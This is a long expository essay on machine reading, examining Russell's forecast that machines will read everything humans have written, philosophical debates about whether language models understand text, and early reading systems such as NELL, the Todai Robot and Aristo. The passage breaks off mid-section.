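# Machine reading and the forecast that machines will read everything humans have written

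## The forecast and what it claims

Machine reading is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to build computer systems that take in written text and use its content, for instance to answer questions, combine documents or choose a course of action. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, already listed the use of language among the things machines should be made to do. Today, language models do most machine reading. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT is the best-known product that uses them.

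In the April 2017 TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, took up a remark by Noriko Arai, whose team had built a robot to sit university entrance exams. Machines did not yet read, he said, "at least with understanding". He predicted that they would, and that very soon afterwards they would have read everything people have ever written. With that much information, and an ability to look further ahead than people can, they would then make better decisions in the real world than people do.

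The talk began with Go, at which a program had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the year before. Go programs win largely by looking ahead through far more sequences of moves than a person could. But everything relevant on a Go board is visible, while the real world is, in Russell's words, "a lot less visible". Russell seems to have brought up reading as a way for machines to learn about what they can't see, though he did not say that reading alone would be enough.

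Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), published two years later, gives the reasoning at more length. Russell argues on page 79 that people hand down what they know through language. Some of that knowledge is plain fact, such as the density of copper, but much of it is in the concepts themselves. The word "copper" picks out a collection of atoms about which there are many useful things to say, whereas a word for a random collection of atoms would be useless. A machine that really understood language could acquire all this knowledge and bypass "tens of thousands of years of learning". Russell adds on page 94 that a person can read and understand one book in a week, while a machine could do the same for all 150 million books ever written in a few hours, since adding chips lets it read more books at once. On page 90, Russell concludes that more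 information and longer foresight "lead inevitably to better real-world decisions".

The word "inevitably" is conditional here, because the passage is about machines that can also invent high-level actions. These are units of planning, such as "buy a plane ticket", that bundle together millions of small movements. Russell called this ability the most important step still needed for human-level AI and suspected that nobody yet had the complete answer. The machine he describes on page 90 has therefore read a great deal and can also plan in a way that no machine could in 2019.

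Russell hoped such a machine could make connections that human experts miss. In an aside on page 95, he suggests that biologists may already have enough experimental evidence to devise a cure for cancer but have not put it together. He reasons that a thousand experts keep what they know in separate brains and communicate slowly, mostly in meetings, a problem that a single machine would not have if it had read all their papers.

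How well the machine has to read is less clear. In the talk, Russell said it would need to understand what it reads, but on page 74 of the book he asks only for "basic reading capabilities". He expects the gain to come from how much the machine reads rather than how deeply. Such a machine could read everything "by lunchtime", whereas it would take 200,000 people reading full time just to keep up with what the world now prints. On page 75 he adds that even a system limited to simple factual statements would probably be far more powerful than a search engine if it could combine those statements across all languages. Russell set a similar standard in an interview with Martin Ford, printed as the chapter *Stuart J. Russell* in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*. There he describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches human abilities across the board, and says it would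 surpass every human reader once it got past "kindergarten reading level".

A system that collects simple facts could be excellent at answering questions and still be poor at judging what those facts together imply. Russell's own example of such judgment is predicting the outcome of Watergate from the documents available at the end of 1973. The forecast about decisions seems to require this more demanding kind of reading.

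On page 77 of the book, Russell puts superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, at "say, eighty years" away, and notes that most researchers expected human-level AI much earlier, around the middle of this century. He does not say when machines will understand text, only that they will have read everything humans have written "very soon afterwards."

Russell's sense of the timing has shifted since, though not in one direction. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than they had previously believed. Two years later, in Damian Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell said that the danger from such machines "feels quite a lot closer" but doubted that language models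 would lead to them. In early 2026 he still placed AGI several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a third-party podcast summary and so a weaker source than the others.

### Four claims in one

The forecast runs together several things that could come true or fail separately. Pulled apart, it makes four claims:

1. Machines will come to understand what they read.
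2. Soon after that, they will have read everything people have written.
3. Having read it, they will possess the knowledge in it.
4. That knowledge, together with longer foresight, will let them make better decisions than people can.

The talk never quite states the claim about possessing knowledge, but it assumes that a machine that has read everything will have more information. This isn't true of people, who can read a textbook and remember little of it. Whether it is true of machines is an open question that depends on how they read.

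Knowing what people have written is also different from knowing the world, a point Russell raised himself. Later in the TED talk, he proposed that machines also use the complete library to learn what people value, since most writing is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. When the host asked about a robot that reads literature, Russell replied that books are "very biased in the evidence they contain", being mostly about kings, princes and elite white men. A machine that read everything might correct some of this bias by comparing sources, but it could not recover what nobody wrote down.

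Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Counting can show whether machines have read everything, once one has decided what to count. Whether they understand is partly a question for testing and partly a philosophical dispute over what any test could establish. Finding out what a model knows requires examining its internals as well as questioning it, because a model can contain a fact and fail to produce it when asked. Finding out whether machines make better decisions than people requires having both decide on the same problems and scoring their decisions against outcomes.

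The forecast as Russell gave it needs all four claims to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. But machines might also come to make better decisions without relying on reading. Go programs surpassed the best human players without reading any text, and something similar might happen in other areas. If reading turned out to add little, the forecast would be wrong about the means but could still be right that machines will make better decisions.

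### Three ways for a machine to read

A current language model can take in a text in three ways, and "has read" means something different in each.

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into units called tokens. A token can be a symbol, part of a word or a whole word, and averages about three quarters of an English word, so a book of 75,000 words is about 100,000 tokens. The model is in effect a very large circuit whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on several hundred billion words.

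Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and the first way it reads. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "happy", for example, "birthday" should get a much higher probability than "under". The training procedure then changes the parameters very slightly so that the token that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. When pretraining ends, the model no longer has access to the text and keeps only what these small changes have stored in its parameters.

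The context window is the text a model can take in at once while it is answering. The model has access to the exact wording of this text, so it can quote it, compare two passages or notice a contradiction. This kind of reading doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model retains nothing of the text once it is out of the window. The window is also limited in size. Russell put the window of the 2023 ChatGPT at about 3,000 words, so a 75,000-word book would have filled it 25 times. Several developers now offer windows of a million tokens, enough for about ten such books.

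Retrieval is a way around the limited size of the context window. A search program picks out passages from a collection that seem relevant to a question and places them in the window for the model to read. The collection can be any size, but the model reads only the few passages found by each search. If the search misses the right passage, the model cannot detect the omission.

Suppose a parish history from 1890 gives the year a local bridge fell down, and no other book mentions it. Seeing that sentence once in pretraining changes a model's parameters very slightly, and the model may or may not be able to give the year afterward. If someone places the book in the context window, the model can find the sentence and give the year, but it will need the book again in a later conversation. With retrieval, the answer depends on whether the search finds that page among millions of others.

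The claim that a machine has read ten million books depends on the kind of reading meant. In pretraining, the machine has processed every page but may still be unable to give the year of the bridge. In retrieval, the books are in an index, and the model looks at only a few pages at a time. The claim cannot be true of a context window, because none is nearly large enough to hold that many books. The reader Russell had in mind seems to combine the breadth of pretraining with the close attention of the context window, and none of the three methods provides both by itself.

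### How long it would take

Russell's figure of 150 million books implies a total of roughly 15 trillion tokens, or a little over 11 trillion words, assuming an average of about 100,000 tokens per book. The total changes in proportion to that assumed average, and it leaves out everything people have written other than books.

A person who reads one book a week for 60 years gets through about 3,100. Reading all 150 million books would take about 48,000 times as long. If Russell's "few hours" means five, a machine would have to process more than 800 million tokens per second to read them all in that time.

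This is less extravagant than it sounds, because the work can be divided. Someone who reads 250 words a minute without stopping finishes a 75,000-word book in five hours, or one afternoon. At that pace, 150 million copies of a machine, reading one book each, would finish the whole library in the same time. But no copy would have read more than one book, and something would still have to combine the results. In pretraining, all the chips do this by adjusting one shared set of parameters. Separate context windows have no such shared store, so the copies would have to pass notes to one another, rather like the experts in their meetings.

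In the December 2023 statement to the Senate, Russell said language models had "read and absorbed (in some sense)" thousands of times more text than any human being. The lifelong reader's 3,100 books contain about 230 million words. If "several hundred billion" means 300 to 500 billion, the 2023 ChatGPT had trained on roughly 1,300 to 2,100 times as much, so Russell's description is about right, though slightly high for that model. That much text is still only a few percent of the combined length of all books.

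In July 2023, Russell warned that developers were "running out of text in the universe" to train their models on, as Business Insider reported in *Generative AI tools are quickly 'running out of text' to train themselves* (2023). By the time of his interview with Whitworth, he was saying that they had "used up" all the high-quality text. These remarks make more sense if they refer to good text that is digital and available to developers, which is much less than everything ever written. Russell's evidence in 2023 was also indirect. He inferred that there was not enough good public text left from unconfirmed reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had bought private collections of text.

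Even so, events have not followed the order Russell forecast, in which machines would first understand text and shortly afterwards read everything. In the same month as the warning about running out of text, Russell told the Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT might not be answering questions "in the usual sense" at all, because there were signs that it did not consult a coherent internal model of the world. For example, it had said in consecutive answers that an elephant is bigger than a cat and that neither is bigger than the other. Russell called the evidence anecdotal, and the example dates from December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release.

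## Philosophical arguments about what understanding a text requires

People use the word "understand" for different things, and many arguments about machine reading are partly arguments about which of them matters. When ChatGPT contradicted itself about the elephant and the cat, Russell suspected that it had no coherent picture of the world. Another critic might have objected only that one of the answers was wrong. A third might say that a program that has never seen an elephant can't know what the word means, whatever it answers.

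Understanding a text can mean being able to answer questions about it correctly, work out what it implies and apply it to a case it doesn't mention. It can also mean having an internal model of what the text describes. If the text compares an elephant with a cat, something inside the reader stands for the two animals and their sizes, and the reader's answers come from that model. Or it can mean grasping what the words mean. On many accounts this requires grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for, through perception, action or some other causal link. Some philosophers also require conscious experience.

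A reader can have one of these without the others. A student with a stolen answer key can give correct answers without any model of the subject. Someone who has eaten apples all their life knows what "apple" means but may be unable to follow a page on grafting apple trees.

Russell's forecast is ultimately about decisions, which people judge largely by how they turn out. For the forecast to come true, machines must use texts correctly, including on problems nobody has written about. An internal model matters because it may be the only way to do that. In Russell's Watergate example, a machine would have had to work out what the people involved were likely to do.

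Grounded meaning matters to the forecast only if machines make worse decisions without it. They might do so when a decision depends on how something feels. In the talk, Russell wants machines to predict which life a person would prefer. Mitchell and Krakauer's survey of the arguments on both sides, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), gives the example of a tickle, which people know about because they have bodies. A machine could still learn from books who enjoys tickling and who hates it, though perhaps less well than someone who has felt it.

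### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a program cannot understand was about a reading machine. The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) targeted a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants.

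Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and sending other symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he sends back answers. After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either. He adds that the computer has zero understanding, not a partial understanding like his own of German.

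His opponents held a view he called strong AI, according to which a computer with the right program literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his case against it in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
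3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The usual answer, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, much as a processor is only one part of a computer, and that the whole system, including the rules, notes and stacks of symbols, understands Chinese. In response, Searle has the man memorize everything, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system, but he still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

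According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole and Block both object that the man would not become the system by memorizing it. The result would be closer to multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head, and the English speaker's ignorance would be no evidence about what the Chinese speaker understands. Searle had considered a version of this objection. He replied that the only reason to believe in a second speaker is that the answers are good, and that the dispute is about whether good answers are enough for understanding.

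That seems fair, but it doesn't establish Searle's conclusion. Something else in the room could understand even if the man doesn't, and nothing in the story rules this out or shows that it happens. Since Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, asking the room more questions couldn't settle whether he or his critics are right.

For the same reason, the argument has little bearing on the forecast. A room that answered every medical question as well as the best doctors would be worth consulting even if nobody and nothing in it understood medicine.

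### Learning words from other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) considers learning a language rather than running a program. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols that need defining. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks a language, though scholars have managed something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language.

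Defenders of symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit rules for handling symbols, replied that the symbols only had to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad objected that this understates how hard the connection is to make. To recognize a horse, a system has to find the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and a system that could do this for everything it had words for would have solved most of the problem of cognition. He proposed using neural networks to learn such features from sensory input and attach names to them. Other words could then get their meaning from descriptions that use those names.

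In Harnad's account, a reader who already has some grounded words can learn a great deal from text. Someone who can recognize a horse and a donkey needs only a sentence to learn what a mule is. So even if Harnad is right, a machine would not necessarily have to see or touch everything it reads about.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad's argument is narrower than Searle's, because it applies only to symbolic AI, while Searle meant his to cover neural networks as well. Language models are neural networks, but the networks in Harnad's proposal had sensory input. A model that learns from text alone receives only symbols, so it is in much the same position as the dictionary reader. Many current models also learn from images, which gives them at least some of the contact with the world that Harnad thought necessary.

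### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), apply the worry about grounding directly to language models. They call what a speaker uses an expression to get across a communicative intent, and they define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents they can convey. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, is roughly the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it.

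Intents are about something outside language, and a text contains only the expressions used to convey them. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from text alone has no way to learn the relation between expressions and intents, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a very intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how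 to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and Bender and Koller argue that it would fail at this point.

Searle assumes the machine answers perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They ran a small test by describing the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

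The octopus argument was wrong about what systems built on text prediction would be able to do. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller also imagined a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and must then run a program itself. Chatbots can now do something close to this, since they can often work out what a short program will print.

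The argument is harder to refute as a claim of principle, because it covers only systems that learn from form alone. Chatbots usually also learn from people's judgments of their answers, and often from images. Even the Java code contains unit tests, short checks that pair an input with the output a program should give. Bender and Koller accept that a learner that could recognize these tests would have partial grounding.

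Bender and Koller are also unsure what evidence would count against their argument. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without examples of translation. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those that learn from examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that it might show instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say that about any task a machine masters, so their claim about what is possible in principle can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand which tasks require meaning. Bender and Koller did name some, including the bear example, so one can say that part of their case has failed.

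Their explanation of why more text would not help may be the weakest step. They argue that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep finding new things to say. But a child who has learned to add doesn't need to memorize every sum, and a machine might find similar rules in text.

### Meaning from relations and from history

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that Bender and Koller assume meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and a thing. Some phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine", mean something although no such thing can exist. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to one kind of object. A country could issue stamps that were made of clear glass or too small to see, and they would still be stamps, because a stamp is roughly whatever you pay for and attach to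 a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery. Text contains many clues to such relations.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a learner might recover these relations from text. Human concepts shaped the text, much as gravity shapes the moon's path, and one can infer a theory of gravity from that path. The analogy doesn't prove that text contains enough information to recover the relations, and Piantadosi and Hill treat the question as empirical. If they are right, the relations among a model's internal states should come to resemble those among human concepts. They cite some early successes, including a text-trained model that recovered important parts of how colors relate to one another without having seen any.

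They concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They also list things that the models of 2022 lacked, including the ability to simulate how their own behavior would change their surroundings. That gap seems more serious for Russell's forecast than an incomplete concept of a coconut, because choosing an action requires predicting its effects.

Relations between words don't fully determine what the words mean, though. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories of this kind need some interaction with the world, to connect the sight of a cat with the words "this is a cat" and those words with action. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and behaves like water, has a different chemical makeup. Before anyone knows chemistry,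 people on both planets say the same things about "water" and draw the same conclusions, but their words refer to different liquids.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use this example to argue that if what speakers know doesn't determine what their words refer to, a model's lack of experience need not stop its words from referring. On the view they draw on, a word's reference depends on its history.

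Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, a logic student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the claim to a friend. The claim is false, but it is still about Peano, because Luke's use of the name goes back through other people to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model that learned the name from the same sentence looks more like Luke than like the ants.

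Their case depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. One might require that the model intend to use words as other people do. They answer that young children can have such an intention only implicitly, and they leave open whether a model has even an implicit one. They don't claim to have a decisive argument.

Showing that a model's words refer to things in the world would do little to support the forecast. Luke refers to Peano even though the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong. A model could likewise refer to things in the world while most of what it says about them is false.

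Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the idea that models can borrow meaning from other speakers. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." If she means the animal but the thing in the window is sports equipment, what she said is false, even if everyone took her to mean the equipment. Her intention determines which kind of bat the sentence is about. Sita can borrow someone else's intention when she repeats a remark she overheard, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare. They argue that language models have no intentions that could play this role, so nothing determines what their sentences mean.

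Something inside a model might be able to do this job. When "bank" appears near "water" and "mud", a model's internal representation of the word shifts toward a riverbank, and presumably something similar happens with "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a shift isn't an intention. The model's answers wouldn't show which side was right. But they also accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. If they are right, a doctor could learn something true about a drug from a machine even if its words mean nothing.

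### Signs of understanding inside a model

Other philosophers have examined how models produce their output rather than the output itself. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the common idea in the theory of knowledge that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding of a thing if it brings different descriptions of that thing under one internal representation. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding if it links such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule that connects many facts and no longer has to memorize them.

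Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found a pattern of activity in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the input mentioned the bridge, in various languages, or showed a picture of it. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. To test whether it was just a by-product, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the pattern to produce its answers, which is one of their requirements for a genuine representation.

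Language models now seem, in general, to do more than count which words tend to follow which, contrary to what some skeptics hold. The skeptics' claim is about mechanism, so examining a model's internal workings can refute it. Beckmann and Queloz also describe models that memorize examples for a long time and then suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly, usually becoming simpler inside as they do. A model that can answer new examples this way doesn't need the octopus's infinite list of replies.

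But they report that models still use cruder mechanisms alongside the better ones. The same model may answer one question by applying a rule and the next by relying on a shallow correlation, and a reader may not be able to tell the difference. For anyone relying on a machine's decisions, this is a more practical worry than whether its words refer to anything.

Whether any of this amounts to understanding depends on whether one accepts Beckmann and Queloz's starting point. Someone who sides with Searle could reply that the man in the room already has a good rule for connecting symbols, without understanding Chinese. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association and not by reasoning. That would count against a forecast in which machines draw conclusions from what they read. Their view also seems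 hard to reconcile with models that replace memorized examples with rules, though the strength of this objection depends on how often models do so outside simple tasks.

Studies of models' internals may also bear on grounding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ellie Pavlick's proposal to examine whether models' representations have the structure that grounding would provide, instead of relying on thought experiments alone. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise argues that if language models can refer to things at all, they do so through the relations they have learned. This brings the theories of role and reference closer together but leaves open how much structure would be enough.

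### What behavior can settle

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 people working on language processing. In it, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still uses this result to show how divided the field is. But the question didn't specify which sense, so two respondents could have disagreed while expecting the same machine, because one was thinking of correct answers and the other of lived experience.

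Mitchell and Krakauer themselves doubted that good scores showed humanlike understanding. An early language model called BERT came close to human performance on a test in which it had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. Another group then found that words such as "not" hinted at the right answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing, because it had relied on them rather than on the arguments.

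Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that any test might contain such clues for a model that has read billions of words. Researchers can check a particular test by changing its wording and seeing whether the model's score collapses. Related tests, called Potemkin tests, check whether a model that can define a concept can also apply it. But no one can refute the suspicion about all tests at once, because there could always be a clue that nobody has noticed.

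A more manageable approach is to define understanding for a given purpose. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor offer a way to evaluate it, and proposes a framework in which one chooses which questions a system must answer and what answers and explanations it must give. A machine might then understand tenancy agreements well enough to advise a tenant but understand nothing about poetry. This approach suits the forecast, since decisions are also made within particular fields, but it defines understanding as correct use, so it wouldn't persuade anyone who means something else by the word.

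For some philosophers, better test results may never be enough to show that a machine understands a text. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) cites O'Connor's conclusion that behavior alone cannot show whether language models take part in language games, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which words have their use. The standard objection, which Searle called the other minds reply, is that people also judge one another's understanding by behavior. Anyone who gives a machine's behavior no weight needs another reason to trust behavior in people, such as the similarity of human brains, and would then have to say which similarities matter.

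## Early projects to build machines that read

Much of the work on machine reading went ahead without settling what understanding is. In 2006, Oren Etzioni, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella of the University of Washington proposed machine reading as a research program in its own right and defined it as the automatic, unsupervised understanding of text. "Unsupervised" meant nobody would have to label example sentences by hand for each new subject.

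The definition appears as a formula in DFKI's *Machine Reading & Open Information Extraction* (2011), lecture slides from a German AI research center:

R(C) + B → B′

A reader R processes a collection of texts C and combines the result with background beliefs B to get new beliefs B′. A belief here is only a stored statement.

### From sentences to triples

Etzioni's talk slides, *Open Information Extraction at Web Scale*, divide machine reading into two steps, from text to assertions and from assertions to inferences. In his example of the first step, the program turns the sentence "Edison was the inventor of the light bulb" into invented(Edison, light bulb) and attaches a probability of 0.9. Researchers call this kind of assertion a triple because it consists of two things and a relation between them. In the second step, if the program has read elsewhere that the light bulb is an electrical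 device, a simple rule lets it conclude that Edison invented an electrical device, which neither sentence states.

Earlier programs could extract only relations that someone had named in advance, such as who had succeeded whom as a company's finance chief. Each new relation needed new rules or labeled examples. Open information extraction removed this requirement by taking the relation from the wording of the sentence. In *Open Information Extraction from the Web*, Banko, Cafarella and colleagues (2007) ran a program called TextRunner once over 9 million web pages. It extracted triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them, and the 11 million most probable triples included over a million concrete facts.

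Etzioni distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, a program correctly extracts a false claim, such as "Al Gore invented the Internet". In the second, it extracts a claim that isn't in the sentence, such as above(Iraq, 500 billion dollars) from "The cost of the war against Iraq has risen above 500 billion dollars". He addressed the second kind by trusting a triple more if it appeared in many independent sentences, because a program is unlikely to misread many different sentences in the same way. This method doesn't catch falsehoods that many people repeat.

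Triples also lose part of what a sentence conveys. If a program reduces "Tim Berners-Lee is credited with having invented the WWW" to a triple about inventing, it omits that the sentence is about who gets the credit. TextRunner was close to the collector of simple facts that Russell had in mind, but far from being able to predict the outcome of Watergate.

### The circle of reading and knowledge

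On page 81 of his book, Russell describes the difficulty of acquiring the background beliefs in the formula as circular, because reading requires knowledge and knowledge comes largely from reading. His example is a fourth-grade science test question that asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. A reader has to know already, because the question doesn't explain it, that people will be wearing the skates, that the "surface" is what they skate on rather than what the spectators sit on, and what makes a surface good for racing.

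Many researchers hoped that a machine could learn some facts from easy text, use them to read harder text, and so on. Russell reports that the machine usually picked up mostly false beliefs instead, which made it misread more text and pick up more false beliefs.

The most ambitious attempt, in his view, was the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) at Carnegie Mellon University. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues describe its first 67 days in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010). They gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL searched 500 million web pages for phrases that occurred with the examples, such as "mayor of" before the name of a city. It used these phrases to find more cities, then used the new cities to find more phrases.

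NELL accepted 242,453 new beliefs in this period, of which an estimated 74% were correct. Human judges checked 100 beliefs from each third of the run and found that accuracy fell from 90% in the first third to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Carlson and colleagues attribute part of the decline to NELL having found the easiest facts first.

Some of NELL's errors were traced to earlier ones. NELL had correctly classified cookies as a baked good. It then found pages about web browsers that said cookies "are enabled in" something, treated that phrase as evidence of a baked good, and used it to propose "persistent cookies" as another. A second component, which classified phrases by their form, accepted the proposal because the phrase ended in "cookies". The design relied on the components making different mistakes, but here they made the same one. This version of NELL also never removed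 a belief it had accepted.

Between 2010 and 2018, according to Russell, NELL acquired over 120 million beliefs but was confident in only 3% of them. It relied on human experts to remove errors, such as the beliefs that Nepal is another name for the United States and that value is a farm product, usually "cut into basis". NELL had low confidence in the other 97%, but they were not all false. Russell calls the process a "downward spiral", which is too harsh for NELL as a whole, because its developers found that the beliefs it was most confident in became more accurate over the years. But after eight years of nonstop reading, NELL still needed human correction.

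### Machines that took exams

IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, avoided much of the circle because the answers it needed were usually written down somewhere. Arai and Matsuzaki explain in *The impact of A.I. on education* (2014) that programs of this kind can often find the right keyword by searching documents, ranking the results, checking which words tend to occur together and filtering out answers of the wrong type. Russell says Watson could extract simple information from clearly stated facts but couldn't handle questions that required long chains of reasoning across several sources.

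The Todai Robot project, named after the University of Tokyo, began in 2011 as an attempt to build a machine that could pass Japan's national university entrance test. Noriko Arai wanted to find out what AI could not do. She and Matsuzaki found that fewer than 10% of the test's problems were of the kind Watson was good at.

The team used different methods for different subjects. For mathematics, the software translated each problem into a logical formula and passed it to an algebra program. For true-or-false history questions, one technique turned each statement into several factual questions, ran them through Watson's search engine, and reached 65% accuracy. In a 2013 mock exam, the software scored 387 out of 900, while the average student scored 459.5. The software's score was high enough to get into 404 of Japan's 744 private universities. It beat the average student in history but got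 only 52 out of 200 in English. People had marked up the structure of the exam papers for it beforehand.

By 2016 the robot had a deviation score above 57, on a scale where 50 is average, which put it in the top 20% of final-year students, according to *The Limits of AI*. Fujitsu (2016) announced that it reached 76.2 in mathematics on a University of Tokyo mock exam. But its overall results had barely changed from the year before, and the team shifted its focus to written answers. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The robot did well on questions it could answer without understanding them, for example by running an algebra program or searching for a date, and badly on the others.

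This raised the question of how the students it had beaten were reading. Arai, Todo and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines*, gave 1,758 junior high school students short questions on sentences taken mostly from textbooks. On one question, only half of the ninth graders correctly picked the picture of a circle passing through the origin of a graph. On questions about what follows from a sentence, 66% of seventh graders and 42% of ninth graders did no better than guessing.

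These figures probably overstate the problem. Students had only four minutes for each type of question, so they gave few answers, and Arai and colleagues counted anyone whose score was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. A student who understood a fair amount could still fall into that group. But the result on the circle question doesn't depend on that statistical test, and the schools were in a city with good results on national tests. If many students can pass exams without reading well, passing an exam is weak evidence that a machine reads well.

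The Allen Institute for AI tested its Aristo system on the science exams from which Russell drew his roller-skate question. The best system of 2016 had scored 59.3% on eighth-grade questions. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that Aristo reached 91.6%. Aristo combined eight solvers, one of which tried to link a question to an answer through a network of triples, but by then the best solvers by far were built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

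Aristo answered only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Since BERT had relied on words that gave away the answer in another test, Clark and colleagues checked for similar clues by giving a version of Aristo the answer options without the questions. It scored 38%, against 25% for guessing, so clues could explain only a small part of its success. Aristo still made odd mistakes. When asked roughly how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth, it found several sentences giving the time as about 27.3 days, but chose 365 days over 30.

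Language models also improved the Todai Robot. In 2019 its English team scored 185 out of 200 on the national test, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. The language model XLNet accounted for 154 of those points, and methods built for specific question types, including a pronunciation dictionary, added the rest.

In 2026 a Japanese company, LifePrompt, gave that year's University of Tokyo entrance exams to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose chatbot. It scored 503 out of 550 in the sciences, 50 points more than the best human candidate, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) adds that it got full marks in science-track mathematics, up from 38 out of 120 a year earlier. It did poorly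 on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, scoring only 25%.

### What broke the circle

BERT learned by guessing words that its developers had hidden in a text. The models behind today's chatbots learn by predicting the next token. Neither needs a store of beliefs to begin with. An invented sentence shows how much the second task can teach:

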